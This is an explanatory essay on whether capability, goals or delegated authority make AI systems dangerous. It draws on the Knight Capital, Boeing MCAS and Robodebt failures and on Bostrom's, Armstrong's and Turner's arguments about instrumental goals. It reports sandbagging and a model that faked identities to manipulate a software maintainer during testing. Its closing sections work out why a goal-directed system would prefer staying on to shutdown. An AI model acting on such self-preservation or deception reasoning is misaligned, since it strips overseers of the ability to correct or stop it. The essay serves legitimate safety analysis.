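# Agency versus intelligence: whether capability alone makes an AI system dangerous, and what goals and delegated authority add

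## What do capability, goals, agency and authority mean?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. People in the field disagree about whether the danger comes from how much a system can do, what it aims at, or how much people let it do. The disagreement mattered less when the programs that were best at something difficult, such as chess, could not act on anything else. AI companies now build *agents*, which are programs that use a large language model (software that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce language) to plan a task and carry it out by operating other software, with little supervision. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or, with some added tools and a payment card, do a company's purchasing.

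The argument is hard to follow partly because people use the same words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" and traces the confusion back to the 1970s. Even the leading developers define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own process and use of tools. Only OpenAI's definition mentions a person whom the system serves.

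### Four systems compared

| System | How capable it is | What it steers towards | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: it reads one temperature and compares it with a setting | The temperature that someone set | Switch the heating on and off |
| Chess program | Better than any human at chess, useless at everything else | Winning the game | Choose its next move |
| Model that only answers questions | Highly, across many subjects | Little beyond giving an answer, though this depends on its training | Return text to whoever asked |
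| Agent that spends a company's money | Highly, across many subjects, and able to operate software | Finishing its task, such as keeping an office supplied cheaply | Place and pay for orders within a budget |

*Capability* means what a system can do when it uses its abilities in full. A test score can understate it. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, mentions anecdotal evidence of "sandbagging", where a model strategically does worse on a test than it could. *Intelligence* is general capability, meaning the ability to acquire knowledge and use it well across many kinds of task. The chess program is very capable but has hardly any intelligence in this sense.

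A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, whether people gave the system that goal or training produced it. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system uses its capability to bring a goal about. The thermostat is highly goal-directed by this definition, because it can do almost nothing, but everything it can do goes into holding the room at the set temperature. The question-answering model is close to the opposite. It could draft a plan for nearly anything, but it uses little of that ability to bring about any outcome until somebody asks.

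The thermostat is the simplest example of a *controller*, a device or program that compares a measurement with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, pioneers of the study of feedback, with showing that this loop is enough to make purpose mechanical. Ferreira adds that feedback explains how a system regulates its behaviour once it has a target, but not which of several targets should count at a given moment or whether the system has permission to act on any of them.

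### Three properties that come in degrees

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is unusually explicit in distinguishing these properties. Drawing on earlier work by the AI researchers David Krueger and Max Tegmark, it describes three "pillars of agency", and a system can have more or less of each.

In their account, intelligence covers knowledge, efficient use of memory, and the ability to reason from that knowledge. Developers can keep it low by training a system for one job on limited data.

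Affordances are the actions open to a system, which determine what it can change. Bengio and colleagues illustrate a lack of affordances with a person who has locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example is idealised, since many real patients can communicate by moving their eyes. It is also hard to remove all of a software system's affordances. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system confined to an isolated computer still has some, because its human operators read what it writes.

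Goal-directedness is the least intuitive of the three. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, may or may not qualify, depending on how it is trained. Suppose that 30 per cent of the medical scans with a certain look show a tumour. The usual training method gives the classifier a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The classifier keeps its average penalty lowest by reporting the true frequency, 0.3, which favours neither answer. If the developer counts every tumour twice, the lowest average penalty comes from reporting (2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7), or about 0.46. The scans are the same, so the extra 0.16 comes entirely from the developer's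 choice to favour one answer, and that arbitrary choice is what Bengio and colleagues mean by a preference.

They apply the same test to language models. A model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no preference among outcomes. Developers usually then add one by training the model to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Even without that training, an outside program can feed the model a written goal at every step and carry out the actions it outputs. The goal is then in the surrounding program, so it is safer to ask about the goals of the whole system than those of the model alone.

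Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would deal with most of the ways people could lose control of it. They base their proposed "Scientist AI" on that claim. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

The three properties may be harder to separate in practice than in theory. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, argue that acting is one of the main ways a system becomes intelligent. Their example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself, and whose play improved as its developers removed human input. But their argument is about where capability comes from, and a finished system can still have a lot of one property and little of another, as the chess program and the question-answering model do.

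Two more terms describe what can go wrong with goals. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goal a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intended. If a company wants a well-stocked office at a fair price and its purchasing agent pursues the smallest possible invoice, the agent is misaligned, even if the only result is poor-quality paper. An *instrumental goal* is something a system pursues because it helps with a further goal. For the purchasing agent, keeping its login would be an instrumental goal, because it can't buy anything without it. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation and control over one's surroundings as instrumental goals that would help with almost any aim.

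### What a system can do and what it may do

The word "affordances" covers only what is possible, so possibility and permission need separate names. *Access* means the actions a system is technically able to take, permitted or not. *Authority* means the actions and decisions that a person or organisation permits it to take on their behalf.

An incident from 2026 shows that an AI system can have access without authority. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before their release, was running a cyber-security test on Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic. As Fourie recounts it, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. It had the access it needed to do this but not the authority, and the institute titled its report "unsanctioned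 agent behaviour during cyber testing".

*Delegation* is giving a system authority while keeping the right to override it or withdraw the authority. Ferreira distinguishes ending an agent's authority, which the customer who authorised it can do, from ending its operation, which the company that runs it can do. The customer and the company may be different parties, so an agent can keep running after the customer withdraws permission. Withdrawing permission also doesn't by itself close an account or cancel a payment card.

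*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. It can vary independently of authority. For example, a purchasing agent with a million-dollar budget might need a signature for every order, while one allowed to buy only printer paper might need no approval. Autonomy can also vary independently of capability, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a separate design decision.

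*Power* is the ability to change one's surroundings, including what other people do. Access and influence both contribute to it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on their effect on the world. It gives 1 to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and 2 to ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 could only produce text, but its answers could change what people thought and then did, whereas AlphaGo's moves changed nothing outside a game. A Waymo self-driving car, which moves through real traffic, gets a 4.

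### Three incompatible uses of "agency"

In its broadest sense, agency is any effective action. *Extended Creativity* (2025) includes a "causal agency", which is the capacity to produce effects. By that standard, a thermostat is an agent. The philosopher Luciano Floridi also ties agency to effective action. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by Floridi, describes AI as a new form of agency because it acts successfully without understanding or intention.

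A narrower use reserves "agent" for systems that pursue goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, for example, describe AI agents in terms of goal-directed action under limited outside control, and do not require anything like human beliefs or desires. Chai and Railton are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a very modest agent, since it maps a room and responds to the dust it finds. They note that people do not usually count a program that only recognises handwritten digits as an agent, because it takes no action beyond its prediction.

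The strictest definitions of agency require an agent to have goals of its own. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a May 2026 symposium at which the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted agents in the philosophical sense, which pursue their own ends, with AI systems, whose goals come from outside. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) denies on similar grounds that AI systems have agency in any meaningful sense. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies the idea to lying, with the example of a person who reads a misleading script aloud. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script. Xabier Barandiaran, another philosopher at the symposium, required more: an agent must actively maintain itself, and outcomes must matter to it. He therefore described current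 AI as intelligence without agency, which is nearly the reverse of Floridi's description of the same technology, though the two could agree about everything the systems do.

Several typologies from 2026 are attempts to resolve this confusion by distinguishing degrees or kinds of agency. At the symposium, Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed three levels. Minimal agency requires goal-directed, adaptive behaviour; intentional agency adds beliefs and desires; and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on and revise them.

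Others score agency on several dimensions instead of assigning a single level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose framework *Nature* published in 2026, score autonomy, efficacy (effect on the world), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, and Chai and Railton, in a paper they updated in July 2026, use seven. All three lists include autonomy and something about goals, but they cover different aspects of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a higher score for goal complexity than AlphaGo because it could handle more complicated requests. AlphaGo is the clearer case of a system with a goal under Bengio and colleagues' test, since it plays to win.

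None of the three lists has a dimension for permission, but permission is decisive in Ferreira's typology. An agent is "delegated" if somebody holds a revocable mandate over it and "autonomous" if nobody does, regardless of where its goals came from. A program that plays games against itself is therefore autonomous, even though its designers chose its goal. Fourie instead classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. A corporation, for example, is a legal, collective, non-human agent. This classification is meant to let lawyers ask who or what can create duties and liabilities without first settling whether a machine can be a moral agent.

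From here on, *agency* means pursuing goals by acting on the world, and it comes in degrees. The widest sense of the word is too loose to help with questions of danger, because it includes everything that has an effect. The strictest sense matters for blame and moral status, but a system can do damage while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Bengio and colleagues use the word slightly differently, counting intelligence as part of agency. Separating intelligence from agency makes it possible to ask what each contributes.

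### Four claims about where the danger lies

"Dangerous" can also mean more than one thing. Bengio and colleagues' claim is about loss of human control, and they warn separately that a person could misuse even their goal-free system, for instance to design a biological weapon. A claim about danger could therefore be right about loss of control and wrong about misuse. There are four positions to distinguish.

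- Enough capability is dangerous by itself. On this view a system that is good enough at planning, persuasion or hacking is a hazard whatever it aims at and whatever anyone permits. A very capable system that stayed harmless because it lacked a goal, or lacked any means of acting, would count against it.
- Capability is dangerous only with goals. The question-answering model would then be safe however much it knew, and the trouble would start when something made it steer towards an outcome. The evidence to look for is serious harm from a capable system that was steering towards nothing.
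- The danger depends mainly on authority. A mediocre program in charge of the payments would be a bigger worry than a brilliant one that can only give advice. Great harm from a system acting on authority that nobody gave it would be a problem for this position.
- Only a combination is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues hold a version of this, with intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness as the ingredients. Their version would fail if a system did the kind of harm they describe with one ingredient almost absent. It is also a claim about access, and someone who put authority in its place would be making a different one.

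## How can a simple control system do serious harm?

A system can do a lot of damage with very little capability. Since 2012, a share-trading program, a piece of flight software and a government debt calculator have each caused a disaster, though none of them could plan even a simple task. Each controlled something important and acted on a wrong or missing measurement.

### A heater with a stuck sensor

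A controller repeatedly takes a measurement, compares it with a target and acts. The repetition matters most because each new measurement shows how much of the job is left.

A water heater with a target of 60 °C might measure the temperature once a minute and apply one unit of heat for every degree of error. Each unit warms the tank by 0.5 °C a minute, ignoring heat loss. If the water is at 50 °C, the error is 10 degrees, so the heater applies 10 units and the water reaches 55 °C a minute later. The error is now 5 degrees, so the heater applies 5 units and the water reaches 57.5 °C, then 58.75 °C a minute after that. The heater applies less heat each minute as the water approaches the target.

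Now suppose that the sensor sticks at 50 °C. The heater computes an error of 10 degrees every minute, however hot the water gets, and keeps applying 10 units. The heat it adds is

temperature rise = 0.5 × units applied × minutes

which comes to 100 °C in 20 minutes. A tank that was already at 60 °C would reach boiling point after 8. The target is still exactly the temperature the owner wants, so there is nothing wrong with the heater's goal.

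Two things would limit the damage: a cap on how much heat the heater may apply, and a person who steps in early.

| Most heat allowed | Rise if someone stops it after 4 minutes | Rise after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 20 °C | 100 °C |
| 2 units | 4 °C | 20 °C |

With these numbers, cutting the heater's authority to a fifth helps as much as noticing the fault five times sooner. But the cap also slows normal heating. With a working sensor and a tank at 20 °C, the 10-unit heater gets the water past 58 °C in 9 minutes, while the 2-unit heater takes 38 minutes to reach that temperature. People usually give a system more authority so that it can do its job faster or better, but as with the heater, this also leaves them less time to notice a fault before it does harm.

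A more intelligent heater might have caught the fault. Water that has received 10 units of heat for several minutes should be warmer, so a reading that never changes suggests a broken sensor. A program with even a rough model of the tank could detect this and switch itself off. In that case, more intelligence would have meant less harm, so capability can reduce danger as well as create it.

### Knight Capital's missing counter

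Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million, mostly because of a programming mistake it had made seven years earlier. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

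Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, was designed to send small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending small orders, because it no longer had a counter to stop it when the customer's order was full.

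The router turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, so other investors also got prices they would not otherwise have got.

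Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were piling up. But it had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, so the router's access far exceeded its authority.

Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Senior people saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

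Properly enforced limits on the system's authority would almost certainly have prevented most of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the account's $2 million limit. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of those positions, and at that rate a $2 million position would have lost around $140,000. A real cut-off would overshoot the limit a little, because some orders would already be on their way. The technology for automatic cut-offs was already in use at Knight, where one trading group had strategies that shut down when they passed their loss limits.

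It is less clear that a more intelligent router would have helped. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were full, but the router never received this information, and better reasoning would not have supplied it. The router had received 212 orders and sent out millions, but detecting that mismatch only requires counting. The SEC lists a comparison of outgoing and incoming orders among the checks that Knight lacked. The technicians, who were far more intelligent than any router, misdiagnosed the problem and so made things worse.

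The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

### MCAS and the second push

Knight's shareholders lost money. Boeing's flight-control software contributed to the deaths of 346 people.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, when its nose is steep relative to the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings stop providing enough lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Its rule was roughly to push the nose down if the angle of attack read too high, by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Each aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only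 one on any given flight. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

Aviation engineers use the word "authority" for how far a system may move a control surface. In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

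MCAS could also activate repeatedly. According to the summary of a review by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, MCAS reset when a pilot used an electric switch to bring the nose back up and then let go. If the sensor still read high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser a fixed amount from its current position, so the effect could build up, as with the stuck heater. After enough pushes, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the control column.

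Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated the plane's sensor, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crash. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and another 157 people died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a familiar fault and deal with it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee found this result in six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018, but no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. On the same day that its managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The Lion Air crew faced several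 alarms at once, all from one bad sensor, while a system that their manual did not describe was moving the tail. After that crash the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, but it did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second crash.

Boeing built versions of MCAS with less authority, which provide unusually good evidence on whether less authority would have helped. The version on its KC-46 military tanker could push only once per activation and not very far, used at least two sensors, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. The repaired 737 MAX has similar limits. According to the FAA, its MCAS now uses both sensors, acts once per event, and has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to fly the aircraft. The trade publication Leeham News, in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, remarks on how little Boeing needed to change to make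 a false activation harmless.

Boeing raised the limit for a reason, so the 0.6-degree version might not have solved the handling problem at low speed. But the limit on repetition alone would probably have been enough. The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS many times before they lost the aircraft, which suggests they could have coped with a single push.

More intelligence would not have helped MCAS while it relied on one sensor, because a false high reading from that sensor looks the same as a real one. A system that also checked airspeed and altitude would have run into trouble too, because the bad sensor corrupted some of those displays. MCAS could have compared the reading with one from the second sensor, on the other side of the nose, which takes almost no intelligence. Human intelligence did save the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when MCAS also activated and the crew landed safely.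 But an aircraft is badly designed if its crew has to diagnose a fault in a few seconds. The FAA came to much the same conclusion when it required that safe flight no longer depend on how quickly pilots respond.

### Robodebt's imaginary fortnights

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from about 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme fits the pattern of a controller more loosely, because it compared two figures and demanded money back without then checking whether the demand was correct.

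People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the scheme took the tax office's figure for a person's yearly income, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly reports. If they did not match, it automatically raised a debt. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out.

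A student might work for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then study for the other half, earning nothing and claiming benefits. Even if the student reports everything correctly, the scheme averages the yearly income of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight and finds $1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student hid none of this $13,000, which was earned during the half-year of work. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later official inquiry, makes the same point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The method treated people as if they earned steadily all year, which is especially unlikely for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

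*Accountability and justice*, which argued for that inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Information Age gives a higher figure of 526,000 people who received debt notices. Some people took out loans or drained their retirement savings to pay money they did not owe. The inquiry, a Royal Commission, reported in 2023, and Prime Minister Albanese quoted its verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The scheme also made no financial sense. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes the projected savings as unreal and counts the settlement of a class action and the cancellation of the debts among the scheme's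 economic costs.

Speed can't explain why nobody stopped the Robodebt scheme. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, notes that it was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government kept raising debts from averages alone for nearly three more years, until November 2019. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

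Most of the false debts would never have gone out if the software could only have flagged mismatches for officials to investigate, and those officials had been required to check payslips. But a department determined to recover money could have told its staff to approve the averages, and the same debts would have gone out more slowly with an official's signature on them. The department's own authority most needed limiting. Raising debts in this way broke the Social Security Act, so the department had given the software a permission that the department itself did not have.

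Greater intelligence would have reduced the harm only if the program had been able to refuse, or if someone in charge had been willing to act on its findings. A more intelligent program would easily have detected that a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and it might have requested more evidence. But plenty of people had already noticed the problem, and the department carried on.

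### Correction that comes too late

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can escape human control by being faster than people, even if it is no more intelligent. People can in principle criticise and correct a machine, but by the time they understand what it is doing, the criticism may be useless. He compared this to a driver who hits a wall before he can notice it and brake. In such cases, Wiener wrote, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified".

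Wiener reasoned that human control is itself a feedback loop. To stop a machine in time, people need a way to intervene and enough information to know that they should. He compared lacking that information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the patient falls over because the body gets no signal about its own position. At Knight, somebody could have disconnected the router at any moment, but for 45 minutes nobody understood what it was doing.

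Wiener also worried about the purposes people give machines. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener's modern version was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory might make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want.

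The three disasters show how the two worries differ. Knight and MCAS had acceptable purposes but acted faster than people could work out what was wrong. Robodebt's purpose was wrong, or at least its rule was a poor proxy for that purpose, and there was ample time to correct it. Robodebt looks more like paralysis than Wiener's ataxia, since the information was in the newspapers.

Wiener's remedy was for human understanding to keep pace with machines. That has become harder since he wrote about draughts programs, some of which could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. The heater example suggests an easier remedy that he did not discuss, which is for people who can't react faster to limit how much the machine does before they react.

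Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a broader account, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem. People identify constraints that a system must not violate, such as "never push the nose down further than the pilot can correct", and an accident happens when nothing enforces them. Engineers had traditionally explained an accident as a chain of failures, in which one broken part causes the next to break. Leveson argued that this does not explain many accidents involving software, because software can do exactly what its programmers specified and still cause a disaster.

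In her account, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and a model of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when the model no longer matches reality. The controller may then take a harmful action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or continue an action for too long. In the stuck heater's model, the water is at 50 °C when it is actually boiling, so the heater stays on for too long.

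Leveson applies the same analysis to people and institutions. Pilots control the aircraft, managers control the engineers, and a regulator controls the company, each with its own model and feedback. On this view, MCAS was only the lowest of several control loops that failed. In June 2016 one Boeing engineer asked what would happen if the sensor were faulty, and another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That was false, so the engineers' model of their own system was wrong. The regulator's model was out of date. The House Committee reports that Boeing's certification plans did not describe the expansion of MCAS to lower speeds, and that by November 2016 the FAA had left Boeing to check 79 of the 91 plans itself.

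Leveson's approach explains Robodebt better than Wiener's does, because it treats a government that ignores its critics as a broken feedback loop. Its weakness is that it can explain almost any accident. We can nearly always find a constraint that somebody should have enforced, but the approach gives us no way to tell which missing control mattered most. For the two machines that acted in seconds, a hard limit on the lowest loop would have done more to prevent harm than any improvement higher up, because it works even when everyone above it is confused.

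Serious harm therefore does not require much capability, and a system is not safe just because it is simple. This does not show that capability is harmless. The cases are also consistent with the claim by Bengio and colleagues that loss of control requires intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances together. People did eventually switch off the router, ground the aircraft and end the debt scheme, and none of these systems did anything to prevent it. A system that had staying switched on as an instrumental goal would be a different kind of problem, because it might resist being shut down.

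### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2023) argues that people have always assumed anything able to carry out a complicated task successfully must be intelligent, because the only examples they knew were animals, other people, and the gods and spirits they believed in. He writes that "We have liberated agency from intelligence", meaning that AI can carry out such tasks without understanding them.

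He supported the thesis partly by pointing to what language models could not do. He wrote that ChatGPT and its rivals made up references, struggled with simple mathematics and sometimes failed at the most trivial logical inferences. In his example, ChatGPT was asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter and got it wrong. He took this to show the limits of a mechanism that processes text statistically without understanding it.

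That evidence is now out of date. The strongest models prove new theorems in research mathematics, so failures at riddles and sums are no longer evidence that they lack intelligence. Floridi partly anticipated this, noting that such errors tend to disappear soon after people find them. Moritz College of Law's summary of his later lecture repeats his thesis without the examples of failure.

The claim that effective action does not require understanding still holds. Knight's router bought and sold billions of dollars of shares, and MCAS overpowered trained pilots, though neither system had any concept of a share or a crash. They are clearer examples than ChatGPT because nobody disputes that they understood nothing.

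The MCAS disasters do not quite fit Floridi's idea of agency. He contrasts AI with a sea wave, which makes a difference to the world but can't learn to make a better one. MCAS is closer to the wave by that test, because it pushed the plane's nose down the same way every time. The disasters therefore support a more basic claim than his thesis, namely that a system can do great harm without understanding or the ability to learn.

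It is also doubtful whether "without intelligence" is still a useful description of the most advanced systems. Floridi uses intelligence to mean real understanding, which a model could lack however many theorems it proved, and whether a model has it is a question for philosophers of mind. But current models have a great deal of intelligence in the sense of general capability. That sense matters more for safety, because a system that can work out how to get round an obstacle is harder to contain than one that can't, whether or not it understands what it is doing. The 2-unit cap works on a heater partly because the heater can't look for a third unit.

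## Why would a capable system with the wrong goal be dangerous?

A more capable heater might find a way round its cap, but it would have no reason to look for one unless extra heat helped it achieve a goal. According to the best-known argument for worrying about advanced AI, a great many systems would have a reason to look for ways round their limits, including some whose goals sound harmless.

### Bostrom's two theses

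In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) built the argument from two claims about *final goals*, the things an agent pursues for their own sake.

The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means that the two can vary independently. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A very intelligent system's only final goal might therefore be to count the grains of sand on one island or to calculate more decimals of pi. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a system like this than one with human-like values.

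The second is the *instrumental convergence thesis*: many different final goals favour the same intermediate goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five, and a system whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi would have a use for them all. It will calculate more decimals if it keeps running and if nobody changes its goal. It will calculate them faster if it reasons better, improves its technology, and gets more matter and energy for building computers. It therefore has reason to pursue survival and wealth even if it doesn't value them for their own sake.

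Bostrom lists several exceptions. Extra resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent without advanced technology, or rivals may already hold them. An agent may also have a reason to change its own goals, for instance if others will only deal with an agent that truly values keeping promises.

### Armstrong's defence of the first thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues in three steps against philosophers who claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have to behave morally.

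He first considers which systems are possible, using AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reward-seeking agent that works equally well for any reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine it designing a system that a real computer could run. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent system could have a particular goal G must therefore believe that even AIXI would fail to design one, and that a human society with vast resources and a million years would fail too.

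Next, Armstrong argues that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals. They could copy any goal that a human has had, including strange ones. They could also take something people do only as a means and make it the system's final goal. A person forced at gunpoint to file papers may put all their ability into the task without becoming any less clever. A program could have the same structure, with one part punishing the other whenever it neglects the task.

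The last step extends this to systems more intelligent than people. Suppose engineers could build an oracle, a superintelligent program that accurately answers questions. They could connect it to a human-level system with goal G, which would query the oracle about the result of each possible action and select the one that best achieves G. Together, the two would form a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that the oracle is possible.

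This last step is the most convincing, because developers already build agents this way. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out, an outside program can hold the goal and use a language model for the thinking. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and some goals are too complicated for any agent to store. His weaker claim, that knowing an agent is intelligent tells you very little about what it wants, serves the argument nearly as well.

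### Why neither thesis is enough

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a superintelligent system could have. It allows for a superintelligent saint as well as a superintelligent paperclip maker, so we can't use it to predict which one engineers will end up with. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote. Armstrong accepts that real designers will aim for a small range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't automatically bring good goals.

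Instrumental convergence isn't alarming by itself either. Money would be useful to a system with the goal of curing malaria, and most people would be happy for it to have some.

Together, the two theses mean we can't assume that a very intelligent system would be too wise to want something bad or pointless, or that a system with a pointless goal would keep out of our way. The pi calculator has nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and the ground beneath them contains matter it could use. This argument is about what a system with a bad goal would do if it could, not how likely anyone is to build one.

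### One outcome against three

Suppose that a system can accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know what the system wants, so we give each of the four outcomes a value at random, independently and in the same way. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best. Three of the four require staying on, so

probability that the best outcome requires staying on = 3/4

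A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it does not value being on, because staying on leaves more outcomes within reach. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, staying on allows *n* others, and each is equally likely to be the one the system most prefers. The probability that it prefers to stay on is then *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 99 per cent with a hundred such outcomes.

This is a small version of the environments that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, analysed. They define the power of a situation *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

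power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

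Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down has no choices left, so it gets 1/2 on average. An agent that stays on takes the best of three random values, which averages 3/4. This 3/4 is a value, unlike the earlier 3/4, which was a probability. Staying on therefore gives the agent 50% more power than shutting down.

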